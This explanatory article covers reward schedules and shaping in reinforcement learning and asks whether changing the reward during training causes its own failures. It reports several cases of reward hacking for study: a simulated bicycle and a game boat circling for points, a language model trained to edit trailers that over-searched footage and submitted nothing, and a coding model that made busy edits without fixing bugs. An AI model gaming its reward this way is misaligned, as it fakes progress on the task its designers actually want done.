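# Reward schedules in reinforcement learning: whether changing the reward during training creates failures of its own

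## Background: rewards, shaping and why designers change the reward

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models. In the textbook version the reward stays the same throughout training, but in practice designers often start by rewarding partial progress and end by rewarding only completion of the task. A rule for changing the reward during training is called a reward schedule, or reward curriculum.

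### How a reward changes behaviour

When a robot arm is being trained to put a block on a shelf, the learner receives a description of the situation, called the state, at each time step. Here the state consists of the angles of the joints and the position of the block. The learner picks an action, such as a command to the motors, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Early in training the policy is close to random, and some randomness has to remain for a good while because the learner gets no information about actions it never tries.

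What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps in the future counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. A learner may therefore prefer a small reward soon to a large one much later, and the choice of γ can determine which behaviour is best.

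To see how the update works, suppose that in some state the policy chooses between left and right, and that the probability of left is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number that starts at zero. The learner goes left, and the attempt ends with a return of 1. REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient algorithms, changes θ by the learning rate times the return times the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action. With a learning rate of 0.4, θ increases by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of left rises from 50% to about 55%. If the return had been 0, θ would not have changed.

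Many modern algorithms also train a critic alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state or action, and the policy update then depends on whether an attempt went better or worse than predicted. Some algorithms also store past experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from it, so that each attempt gets used many times.

### Why sparse rewards teach slowly

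The natural reward for the robot arm is 1 if the block ends up on the shelf and 0 otherwise. This is the task reward. It defines what the designer wants done, and the designer judges the final policy by it. It is also a sparse reward, meaning one that arrives rarely, often only on success. A dense reward arrives on most steps.

Suppose random actions get the block onto the shelf once in 10,000 attempts, and the learner updates its policy after every batch of 500. The chance of a batch with no successes is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. In such a batch every return is zero, so every update is zero and the policy doesn't change. The first success takes 20 batches on average, and the designer needs about 30,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing one. A single success is also weak evidence of which actions helped, because the attempt may contain hundreds of motor commands, most of them irrelevant, and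 the update makes all of them slightly more likely.

A reward guides learning only if it varies with what the learner does, so a nonzero reward can be as uninformative as a zero one. In a standard test problem, a car in a valley has to reach a flag at the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The car loses one point per time step until it reaches the flag. All failed attempts of the same length therefore earn the same total, and the learner has no basis in the scores for preferring one failure to another.

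*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates two meanings of "sparse" reward. A reward can be sparse because few actions earn it, or because it comes only at the end of a long sequence, so that the learner cannot tell which steps deserved the credit. The paper uses a model simple enough to solve analytically. An agent outputs a sequence of velocities that add up to an endpoint, and it earns a high reward only if the endpoint is close to a target. The agent also receives a small penalty for effort.

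In this model, learning is slow mainly because the target is hard to hit. Let E be the squared distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, measured in units of the target's effective size (the learner's own random variation makes the target effectively larger). E shrinks at a proportional rate that scales as e^(−E/2), so a learner that starts at E = 20 at first improves about 13,000 times more slowly than one that starts at E = 1. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but with the usual policy initialisation it does not grow with the number of time steps. Late reward only adds a second phase, in which an agent that already reaches the target straightens its path.

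The second half of that result may not hold for real learners, because the equations track average updates and leave out sampling noise, which is a large part of why long tasks are hard. The policy is also linear, with separate parameters for each time step. The first half is consistent with the calculation above, since in both the slow part is getting from no successes to some. Some sparse tasks need less help than others. Vastola and Rajan also found that the slowdown is polynomial rather than exponential when the target's position varies strongly with features that the agent can observe. The agent's weights then grow for a while during learning, which has the same effect as more exploration.

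### Shaping, and the bicycle that went in circles

The usual remedy is to reward progress. A shaping reward is an extra reward added during training to guide the learner towards the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) writes the training reward as R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping reward. The designer still judges the learner's performance on R alone.

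The robot arm's success rate of one in 10,000 could arise if the task has four stages (reach the block, grip it, lift it, set it down on the shelf) and random behaviour gets through each stage one time in ten. If the designer adds a small reward for reaching the block, about 50 attempts in each batch of 500 will earn it, so the policy can start learning immediately. Once the arm reaches the block reliably, it will also grip it in about 50 attempts per batch, and the policy can then learn from a reward for gripping.

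The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* describes how, in 1943, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two of his students got a pigeon to bowl by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the right movement. Skinner first used the term in print in 1951, in an article on teaching a dog to hold its head high. The trainer rewards every lift above a line on the wall, then picks a higher line once the dog does that often.

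A classic example of shaping going wrong involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance the bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. A sparse reward is poorly suited to this task, because a rider that keeps falling over will never reach the goal by chance. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The learner began riding in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

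Without discounting, the learner could earn more by circling than by riding to the goal, because it gained points for moving towards the goal and lost none for moving away. Suppose the bonus is one point per metre of progress and the goal is 1,000 metres away. A straight ride earns 1,000 points in bonuses and then ends. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns 60 points on the half that heads towards the goal and loses none on the way back. Seventeen laps earn 1,020 points, and the rider can keep circling. A learner that discounts heavily enough would still do better to go straight, because a straight ride earns points about three times as fast while it lasts. Circling was also an easy habit to fall into because, as Randløv and Alstrøm pointed out, circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle.

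If the bonus had been negative on the way back, each lap would have earned a net bonus of zero. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lack this kind of offsetting penalty. Its general fix, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, which a reward that changes during training may or may not meet.

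Riding in circles for the bonus is an example of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward from an imperfect proxy on which the learner trains. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy return lowers the expected true return. This standard is very demanding. If every randomised policy is allowed, any proxy that ranks some policies above others, and ranks them differently from the true reward, is hackable. A dense shaped reward is a proxy for the task reward, so a designer should assume that it can be hacked and ask whether the learner is likely to find a way.

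The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* was supposed to win a race in the video game CoastRunners, where the score comes from hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored well without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) classifies this as badly designed shaping. The reward for hitting targets was meant to guide the boat along the track, but it made circling the best policy, as in the bicycle example.

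### The designer's dilemma

So the designer has two rewards, and neither will do alone. The dense reward can be learned but is wrong in places. The task reward is right but hard to learn. (Right by assumption, at least. Real task rewards have holes of their own, and a schedule that ends on a faulty one will end with its faults.)

In the example of the car in the valley, the obvious shaping reward is a bonus for being close to the flag. But the engine is too weak to climb the hill in one go, so the car has to back up the opposite slope first to gather speed. A bonus for closeness rewards it for staying as far up the near slope as it can get. The designer could work out a better bonus that accounts for speed as well as position, but that requires knowing roughly what the solution looks like. This is fine for a two-dimensional toy problem, but for a robot hand or a program that writes software,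 the designer often hoped to avoid having to work that out.

A reward schedule tries to use each reward when it is most useful, and in theory the case for it is strong. Once the arm in the four-stage example has learned to reach the block, it succeeds at the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, and about 39% of batches of 500 contain a success. Once it can also grip the block, it succeeds about once in 100 attempts. A batch then contains about five successes on average, and fewer than 1% of batches contain none. At that point the task reward is enough to train the arm by itself. The shaping reward is no longer needed and any flaws in it can only do harm, so the natural step is to remove it, either on a timetable set in advance or by a rule based on the success rate.

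This is closer to what Skinner did than most shaping in machine learning is. The dog trainer moves the line up the wall, so a lift of the head that earned a treat five minutes ago now earns nothing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe shaping in the same way. A dog learning to fetch slippers is rewarded first for going into the closet, later only for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The slides also express doubt that such constant tweaking is practical or desirable with robots and algorithms. The bicycle's bonus, by contrast, was a fixed reward, so a schedule didn't cause the circling. A designer who had noticed the circling might well have tried a schedule to fix it.

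Changing the reward during training may create problems of its own, because the learner has already adapted to the old reward. Its policy contains habits built up under that reward, its critic has learned to predict it, and its replay buffer, if it has one, may hold experience scored by the old rules. If the schedule depends on the success rate, the learner's behaviour also helps determine which reward it gets next. Bahrpeyma notes that the classical guarantees assume a fixed shaping function, and that theory gives only limited guidance on how a changing one interacts with learned value estimates and replay.

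None of this proves that schedules are dangerous. If a learner circles for a bonus in the first week and rides to the goal in the second, its designer has lost a week. The problem would be more serious if changing the reward left behind a behaviour that neither the dense reward, nor the sparse one, nor any fixed blend of the two would have produced. The question is whether the change itself adds risks beyond those of the rewards used during training.

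## How schedules from dense to sparse reward are built, and what they gain

Nearly all reward schedules fit one formula. At stage k of training, where a stage may be a single update or a block of many, the learner trains on

reward at stage k = R + w(k) × F

R and F are again the task reward and the shaping reward, and w(k) is a weight that can change during training. If w stays constant, this is ordinary shaping. A schedule from dense to sparse reward starts with a large w and lowers it to zero, so only the task reward remains. The designer can choose every value of w(k) in advance, which is a fixed timetable, or make the values depend on how well the learner is doing, which is an adaptive schedule.

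### Timetables

The simplest schedule is a hard switch, which keeps w at its starting value and then drops it to zero in one step. Linear annealing lowers w by the same amount at each stage, and exponential annealing lowers it by the same percentage. An exponential schedule never reaches zero, so the designer has to cut it off. A cubic curve falls steeply at first and flattens before it reaches zero.

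In the robot arm example, suppose each attempt lasts at most 100 time steps. The shaping reward is w for every step in which the arm holds the block, and the task reward is 1 for putting the block on the shelf, which ends the attempt. A skilled arm can place the block at step 40, which earns 1 but gives up 60 steps of shaping reward. Ignoring discounting, placing the block is the better choice only if 60w is less than 1, so w must be below about 0.0167. If the designer starts at w = 0.05, holding the block for those 60 steps earns 3, while placing it earns 1.

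| Timetable, starting at w = 0.05 | w at update 250 | w at update 500 | w at update 750 | w at update 1,000 | Update at which placing becomes the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switch at update 500 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Linear, reaching zero at 1,000 | 0.0375 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0 | 667 |
| Exponential, halving every 200 | 0.0210 | 0.0088 | 0.0037 | 0.0016 | 317 |
| Cubic, reaching zero at 1,000 | 0.0211 | 0.0063 | 0.0008 | 0 | 307 |

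Three of these schedules change the weight gradually, but the behaviour that earns the most reward still switches from clutching the block to placing it at a single update. Before that update, training wrongly pushes a skilled arm toward clutching. Afterwards, the arm must sometimes let go of the block to learn that placing it now earns more reward.

A designer who knew the threshold could fix w at 0.01 and do without a schedule. With a schedule, the designer doesn't need to know the threshold, because any schedule that ends at zero must cross it. A fair test should therefore compare a schedule with several fixed weights, including small ones, but few studies do this.

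### Adding penalties once the skill is there

Many schedules in robotics start with a simple reward for doing the task, then phase in penalties for things like energy use or jerky movement. This follows the same formula, though it seems to run in the opposite direction. If the final reward is task success minus a penalty C, leaving C out at the start is equivalent to adding a shaping reward of C that cancels it. Phasing in the penalty fades out that shaping reward. The final reward isn't sparse here, but it is still the one the designer cares about and the harder one to learn from.

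Both kinds of schedule were in use by the late 2010s. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids to compete at games such as sumo wrestling. They annealed a dense reward for basic movement to zero, so that in the end only the result of the contest counted. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, trained on shaped rewards with a "team spirit" weight that set how far each of the five players shared in its teammates' rewards. OpenAI raised this weight during training. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) describes a penalty schedule from the same period, in which Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) trained a legged robot mainly to walk at first, then increased the weights on other costs along an exponential curve.

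Reward schedules have also been used to train language models that reason at length before answering. Moonshot reported in 2025 that penalizing long answers from the start slowed learning in its model Kimi k1.5, so it trained the model without the penalty first and added it later.

A robot can often avoid penalties completely by doing nothing, because if it never moves, it uses no energy and never jerks. Until it can do its task, moving brings immediate penalties and almost no reward, so training may teach it to stay still before it discovers that moving can earn more. Freitag and colleagues count this as reward hacking, and they designed a two-stage schedule to prevent it.

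One method splits the reward into a base part, which covers the task and any shaping that helps with it, and an auxiliary part, which covers how the robot should move. The learner trains on (1 − w) × base + w × auxiliary. In the first stage w is zero. In the second stage it rises to a target value, over 200,000 time steps in the main experiments. The second stage begins when the base reward levels off, which the program detects by fitting a line through recent rewards and checking that its slope is close to zero. The base reward must also exceed 1.5 times what a random policy earned, because rewards can also be flat before the learner has started to improve.

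The baselines were the same algorithms trained on the full reward from the beginning. On four robot-arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25, the schedule raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%. On a mobile robot that had to reach a goal around obstacles, success rose from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three target weights. On 12 simulated control tasks, the average base reward rose from 0.419 to 0.594, while the full reward rose only from 0.637 to 0.690. The full reward rose less because learners without the schedule could collect much of it from the auxiliary terms alone. In one task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, the learner performed almost perfectly with the schedule but never learned to spin the object without it.

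Switching from the base reward to the full reward instantly, linearly or along a smooth cosine curve gave similar results, though longer transitions did slightly better. Freitag and colleagues had expected the method to tolerate abrupt changes because the full reward includes the base reward, so the two partly favor the same behavior. A schedule that replaces one reward with an unrelated one wouldn't have this protection. The starting time of the second stage mattered only if it was too early. Starting after 250,000 steps gave worse results than starting after 500,000 or a million, but still better results than using no schedule.

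Learning the task first doesn't help when the final reward makes the task barely worth doing. At a target weight of 0.75, success on the robot-arm tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the schedule. The schedule's first stage is the same at every target weight, so the arms trained with it had presumably learned the tasks and then stopped succeeding at them as the penalties grew.

In an earlier version of the method, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*) switched rewards abruptly, and some policies that succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second. They also found that the benefit came mainly from keeping the trained network, since resetting it at the switch hurt performance badly. In the newer experiments, which used a gradual transition, a reset network was briefly unstable and then did about as well as one that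 was not reset. This may be because the gradual transition gave the reset network an easy reward to relearn from, as well as a store of successful experience. The newer result comes from two tasks with two training runs each, so it may not hold generally.

In the earlier experiments, the gains came from tasks that the learner could master without penalties but not with them. The schedule changed nothing when the learner couldn't do the task even without penalties. It also wasn't needed when doing the task well already kept the penalties low, as in balancing a pole with small movements.

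Other groups have had mixed results. According to Freitag and colleagues, when Leyendecker and colleagues (2022) trained assembly robots on the full reward, training got stuck in local optima (policies that no small change improves), but it succeeded when they raised the constraint weights as the robot improved. Pathare and colleagues (2025) tried a three-stage schedule for autonomous trucks and found it largely ineffective.

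### Fading out a reward learned from demonstrations

In all these cases, somebody had to write the easier reward by hand. Bajaj, Sharon and Stone (2022), in *Task Phasing*, derive it from demonstrations instead. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. The demonstrations don't have to be very good, because the inferred reward is only a starting point. If D is the inferred dense reward, the learner trains on

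R + (1 − β) × D

where β rises from 0 to 1. This is the general formula with w = 1 − β. In the experiments β increased every 200 episodes. Large steps early on and small ones near the end kept training stable.

Bajaj and colleagues prove that if the learner finds the best policy at each value of β, the expected task return never falls as β rises. So if policy A is best at one value of β and policy B is best at a higher one, A cannot have a higher expected task return than B.

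If A also had at least as much dense return as B, it would beat B at the higher β too, so B could not be the best there. If B instead has more dense return, that is its only advantage over A, and it counts for less as β rises. A did at least as well as B at the lower β, so A must do better at the higher β, and again B could not be the best there. The task return of the best policy can therefore only stay level or go up as β rises. For the robot arm that clutches its block, the best policy changes from clutching to placing and never changes back.

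The proof is correct, but it assumes a learner that finds the best policy at each step. A real learner may not, and in the experiments it trained for 200 episodes per step whether or not it had finished learning. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a drop in performance during training.

A second result gives conditions under which the learner can keep up with the changing reward. Many algorithms make only limited changes to the policy at each update, so they search near the current policy. Bajaj and colleagues show that such a learner will reach the best policy for the task reward if the steps in β are small enough and the best policy changes continuously with β. The second condition fails for the robot arm, whose best policy jumps from clutching to placing. It also fails in an example they construct, in which the best first move flips from right to left at β = 0.5. They conclude that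 in the worst case even a tiny step in β can leave the learner with a problem as hard as starting from scratch. To avoid this, they add a bonus for randomness in the policy, which makes the best policy a mixture of the two actions that shifts smoothly as β changes.

On two simulated robot-arm tasks, picking up a block and sliding one to a target, the method's final policies beat both the demonstrator and three rival methods for sparse rewards. The third task was a capture-the-flag game between tanks. The learner stole the enemy flag about five times per episode but never outperformed the demonstrator. Bajaj and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum. They had predicted trouble in such a game, because a dense reward that leads a tank to guard its own flag makes it hard to learn to steal the enemy's.

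The game was not too hard to learn, since a different method by the same group beat the demonstrator. This method gradually transfers control from the demonstrator to the learner and leaves the reward unchanged. On the two robot-arm tasks, it stopped progressing once the learner was in control about half the time, because a single wrong move could drop the block or push it out of reach. Each experiment had three training runs.

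### Sparse reward first

In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for using the sparse reward first, even though dense rewards are meant to help learners get started. Their analogy is with toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue goals. Their experiments compared four arrangements: only sparse, only dense, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. The sparse reward came only at the goal. The dense reward added potential-based shaping, which rewards the learner for getting closer to the goal and penalizes it for moving away. The switches between rewards were abrupt and came one twelfth, one sixth or one quarter of the way through training.

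| Task (higher is better) | Only sparse | Only dense | Sparse to dense, by switch time | Dense to sparse, by switch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a target | 0 | 64.2 | 65.5 / 65.7 / 94.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Moving a cart and pole to a target | 0.14 | 3.9 | 3.2 / 14.6 / 5.3 | 1.6 / 0.4 / 1.0 |
| Cross-shaped maze, second goal | 57.8 | 69.5 | 69.7 / 77.2 / 75.4 | 55.7 / 57.3 / 52.0 |
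| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 / 21.9 / 25.8 | 16.1 / 17.2 / 17.6 |

The zeros for the robot arm are mostly a warning against switching from dense to sparse reward too early, rather than against such schedules in general. The dense reward lasted for at most a quarter of training. Even with the dense reward throughout, the arm reached only 64, so it probably had few successes by the time of the switch. It then got the sparse reward, which had taught it nothing when used alone from the start. Waiting until the arm was succeeding regularly might have given a very different result, but Park and colleagues didn't test that.

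The case for starting with sparse reward is also weaker than the best scores suggest. On the robot arm, two of the three switch times did no better than dense reward alone, and only the latest reached 94. On a lunar-landing task, the middle switch time averaged 63, with enormous variation between runs, against about 140 for dense reward throughout. Choosing the best of three switch times after seeing the results biases the comparison towards the schedule. Still, the results in the two mazes favour the schedule at all or nearly all switch times. This may be because the learner wanders at first and gets more varied experience before it starts moving towards the goal.

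The dense reward in these experiments was also unusually safe. It was potential-based, so Park and colleagues could keep it until the end of training without teaching the learner to prefer something other than the goal. A schedule that removes the shaping is useful mainly when keeping it would eventually do harm.

### A schedule that reduced reward hacking

Zhao, Cao and Hu (October 2026) give the clearest example of such harm, and of a schedule that reduced it, in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight AI model, to edit film trailers. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 tasks from six of the films for testing. The tasks were of four types: choosing shots, putting them in order, setting where each one starts and stops (the rough cut), and adding sound and transitions (the fine cut).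 In each turn, the model reasons and can use tools, for example to look at frames or render a video. An attempt ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit, such as 100 turns.

The outcome reward is a score from 0 to 1 for the finished work. For the first two task types, the score comes from an automatic comparison with the real trailer. For the rough cut, it combines that comparison with an AI grader's score, and for the fine cut it comes from the AI grader alone. Because this reward arrives only at the end, a good turn in a bad attempt is penalized as much as a bad one. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a process reward. A second AI model rated each turn −1, 0 or +1, and the process reward was the average of three such ratings.

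Training used GRPO, a common method for language models that needs no critic. The model makes eight attempts at each task. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its outcome score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely. Zhao and colleagues gave each turn a process advantage in the same way, by comparing its rating with those of the same-numbered turn in the other attempts. The total was

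advantage = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

The weight λ corresponds to w. In one run λ was zero throughout, so only the outcome counted. In a second run it stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In a third it stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then followed a cubic curve, 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³, where u is the update number. On this curve λ was 0.3645 at update 21 and 0.0625 at update 25, and it was zero from update 30 onwards.

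| | Untrained model | Outcome reward only | Fixed process weight | Decayed process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Attempts that hit a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
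| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Images viewed per attempt | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising during training while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The model looked at more and more footage, made three times as many tool calls as it did when trained on the outcome reward alone, and often submitted nothing. It ended up worse at choosing shots than before training. This fits the usual pattern of reward hacking.

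The rating rules could lead to this. A turn could earn +1 for finding new and relevant information, while routine file operations and honest status reports earned 0. Suppose that at turn 40, seven of eight attempts find new evidence and get +1 each, while the eighth submits its finished edit and gets 0. The average rating is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the submission gets a process advantage of about −2.5. At λ = 0.5, this lowers its total advantage by 1.2, so training would discourage the submission even if the edit scored one standard deviation above average. At λ = 0.0625, the reduction is only 0.15. Zhao and colleagues don't give this calculation, but they suggest more generally that the model overused behaviours that had helped it early on and so ran out of turns.

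Decaying the process reward's weight prevented most of the damage. With decay, 6.2% of attempts hit a limit instead of 44.1%, and the overall score was 0.447 rather than 0.334. The decayed run also scored higher than training on the outcome reward alone, so the process reward was useful early in training. The advantage over outcome-only training came almost entirely from ordering shots and from the fine cut, where the score was 45% higher. On the other two task types, the decayed run did very slightly worse.

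The comparison between the fixed and decayed weights is unusually clean because the decayed run started from the fixed run's saved model at update 20, so both runs shared the same first 20 updates. The change came early enough to prevent most of the decline in outcome reward, so this is mainly evidence that a schedule can prevent reward hacking. It is weaker evidence on whether removing a reward can reverse behavior the model has already learned. Twenty updates after the process reward was gone, the decayed run still hit the limits about 20 times as often as the outcome-only run and still viewed many more images.

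The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. Each arrangement had only one training run. Zhao and colleagues chose the decay window after seeing the fixed run's reward curves, so a designer who had to choose in advance might do worse. They also tried only one fixed weight above zero. A constant λ of 0.05 might have prevented the endless searching without any schedule, just as a small constant bonus would have kept the robot arm from clutching its block. The largest gain was on the fine cut, where the score depends entirely on an AI grader of the kind used in training. The experiment shows that this schedule beat this fixed weight, but it doesn't establish that schedules generally beat fixed weights.

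Freitag and colleagues also used a schedule to prevent hacking, but with the opposite timing. The penalties in their robot tasks were easiest to exploit at the start, when staying still was the easiest way to score, so they added the penalties only once the robot would lose reward by staying still. The process reward in video editing did most of its good early and most of its harm late, so Zhao and colleagues removed it later in training. Both schedules withheld a reward when it was most likely to be exploited.

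### When the task reward has nothing to teach

In the video-editing experiment, the process reward faded out and left an outcome reward that could train the model on its own. The outcome reward gave partial credit, and training on it alone raised the model's average score from 0.284 before training to 0.413.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case without a dense-to-sparse schedule. Verma trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software projects. The model typed commands in a sealed environment, and the task reward was 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The first run collapsed within about 30 steps. The model's output became almost completely predictable and shrank to around four tokens (word fragments).

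Verma then changed the set-up step by step. One change added shaping rewards for things like the length of the output, the number of commands run and whether the model produced a code change. Under the task reward alone, every attempt in nearly every group had failed, which left the model nothing to learn from. The shaping rewards solved that problem by making the scores differ, and together with other changes to the algorithm they helped keep training stable.

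But the model learned to edit more files, run more tests and produce more code changes without fixing more bugs. In the last and most stable version, the average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Verma concludes that the shaping terms rewarded activity rather than fixing bugs.

Verma doesn't report fading the shaping out. Whether that would have helped depends on how often the model fixed the bug and how those successes were spread across tasks. If every attempt at every task had a 5% chance of success, about a third of groups of eight would contain at least one success, and the model could learn from those. But the 5% counts attempts that passed some test, which is not the same as fixing the bug, and the best rewards kept coming from the same few tasks. If all the successes came from a tenth of the tasks, with a success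 rate of 50% on each, only about a tenth of the groups would give the model anything to learn from, and those would be for tasks it could already do half the time.

On all the other tasks, fading out the shaping would bring back the groups in which every reward is zero. The busy behaviour would no longer be rewarded, but it wouldn't be penalised either, so training would not push the model to stop. The model would probably go on editing files and running tests to no purpose, or it might collapse again as in the first run.

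Each stage that the four-stage robot arm mastered made it more likely to succeed at the whole task, whereas the coding model's shaping rewards increased its activity but left its success rate roughly unchanged. A designer can check for this problem before fading out the shaping reward by measuring whether success at the real task has risen along with that reward. If it hasn't, the fault lies in the shaping reward or the difficulty of the task, and changing the schedule won't fix it.

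Verma reached a similar conclusion and proposed replacing the reward with on-policy distillation, in which a student model makes its own attempts and a stronger teacher model supplies a target for every token. The student can therefore learn even from attempts that fail. Verma has tested the method only on school-level maths problems, where the student was already almost as good as its teacher. It is still unknown whether the method would get a model of this size to fix real bugs.

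## What would count as a failure made by the schedule itself

Verma's coding model learned to make pointless file edits and test runs while its shaping rewards stayed in place, so that behaviour can't be attributed to a schedule. To attribute a failure to a schedule, researchers have to show that fixed rewards would not have led to the same behaviour, and the result depends on which fixed rewards they include in the comparison.

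### Some fixed reward fits almost any behaviour

The strongest version of the claim, that no fixed reward would have produced the behaviour, is nearly always false if taken literally. For any deterministic policy, meaning one that always picks the same action in the same state, we can define a fixed reward that gives the learner 1 when it does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then gets the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can do better. For the circling bicycle, this would mean rewarding every handlebar movement that keeps the bicycle on its circle.

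Skalse and colleagues prove that every policy is optimal under some reward, and that for a deterministic policy the reward can be chosen to make it the only optimal one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a small exception, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, so no reward can separate them. This exception does little to support blaming a schedule for a failure, because the two policies behave identically.

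A reward that a designer could write only by knowing the bad behaviour in advance does not explain that behaviour. The useful comparison is with the rewards the designer actually used.

### Schedule-made and inherited failures

Park and colleagues define a curriculum as a series of decision problems that differ only in their rewards, together with the times at which training moves from one problem to the next. The problems share the same states, actions, dynamics and discount factor. A fair comparison replaces the changing reward with one that stays fixed throughout training, and keeps those shared parts, the learning algorithm, the starting network and the total amount of training the same. The fixed reward can be any reward in the schedule or any fixed mixture of them. If a schedule starts at R + 0.05F and ends at R, the fixed mixtures are R + wF for every constant w between 0 and 0.05.

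A schedule-made failure is bad behaviour that the schedule produces but that no fixed mixture of its rewards would produce from the same starting point with the same amount of training. An inherited failure is bad behaviour that one of the schedule's rewards would also produce if held fixed. Bad behaviour that the schedule shares only with a fixed mixture of its rewards fits neither definition, but for most purposes it belongs with the inherited failures, since a designer who never changed the reward could also have run into it.

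Training is partly random, so a single odd run proves little in either direction. It is better to compare how often the failure occurs:

excess risk = share of runs that fail under the schedule − highest share that fail under any fixed mixture

In the strict sense, a schedule creates a failure only if the failure never occurs when any one of the schedule's rewards is used alone. But if the failure rate is at most 10% under any single reward and 60% under the schedule, the schedule has still caused failures that its rewards would not have caused by themselves.

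Most of the documented failures around shaping come from the shaping reward itself, not from changing it during training. The endless searching in Zhao and colleagues' video editor appeared when the process reward kept a constant weight. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a learner received an estimate of its progress on the task directly as reward, without a schedule. Its success rate rose and then fell, and some attempts earned a high reward while failing at the task. Using the same estimate as a potential, so that the learner earned only the change in progress, worked much better and prevented the decline without a schedule.

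Two papers on robot control use a schedule to prevent harm that they suspect comes from keeping the reward constant. *Self-Correcting VLA* (2026) compared its usual guidance reward, which fades as the task progresses, with a version whose weight stays constant. With the constant weight, performance on two precision tasks, placing a sphere and inserting a peg, got worse late in training. *AtomicRL* (2026) anneals its shaping reward and argues that persistent extra rewards can pull a robot that is already fairly good towards local gains.

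### What changing rewards can do that fixed ones cannot

One mathematical reason to expect something new from changing rewards is that some goals cannot be expressed by any fixed reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this for rewards that depend only on the current step and not on the history before it.

In one of their examples, a cleaning robot has a red cloth and a blue cloth and must use a different one in the kitchen and the bathroom. Either assignment is allowed. The reward can depend only on the room and the cloth, and the robot always visits each room once. Suppose both permitted assignments earn the maximum, M. Together they earn 2M, the sum of four rewards: red in the kitchen, blue in the bathroom, blue in the kitchen and red in the bathroom. The two forbidden policies, all red and all blue, together earn the same four rewards,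 so they also total 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns M. Any fixed reward that makes both permitted assignments optimal therefore makes the forbidden policies optimal too.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. The share of sets with a match fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward with several components avoids the problem, because it can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

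The cloth example shows less about reward schedules than it seems to, though. No fixed reward can treat the two permitted assignments as equally good while ruling out the others, but the designer can choose red for the kitchen and blue for the bathroom and write a fixed reward for that. Abel and colleagues also set aside how a reward affects the course of learning, which is the reason for using a schedule.

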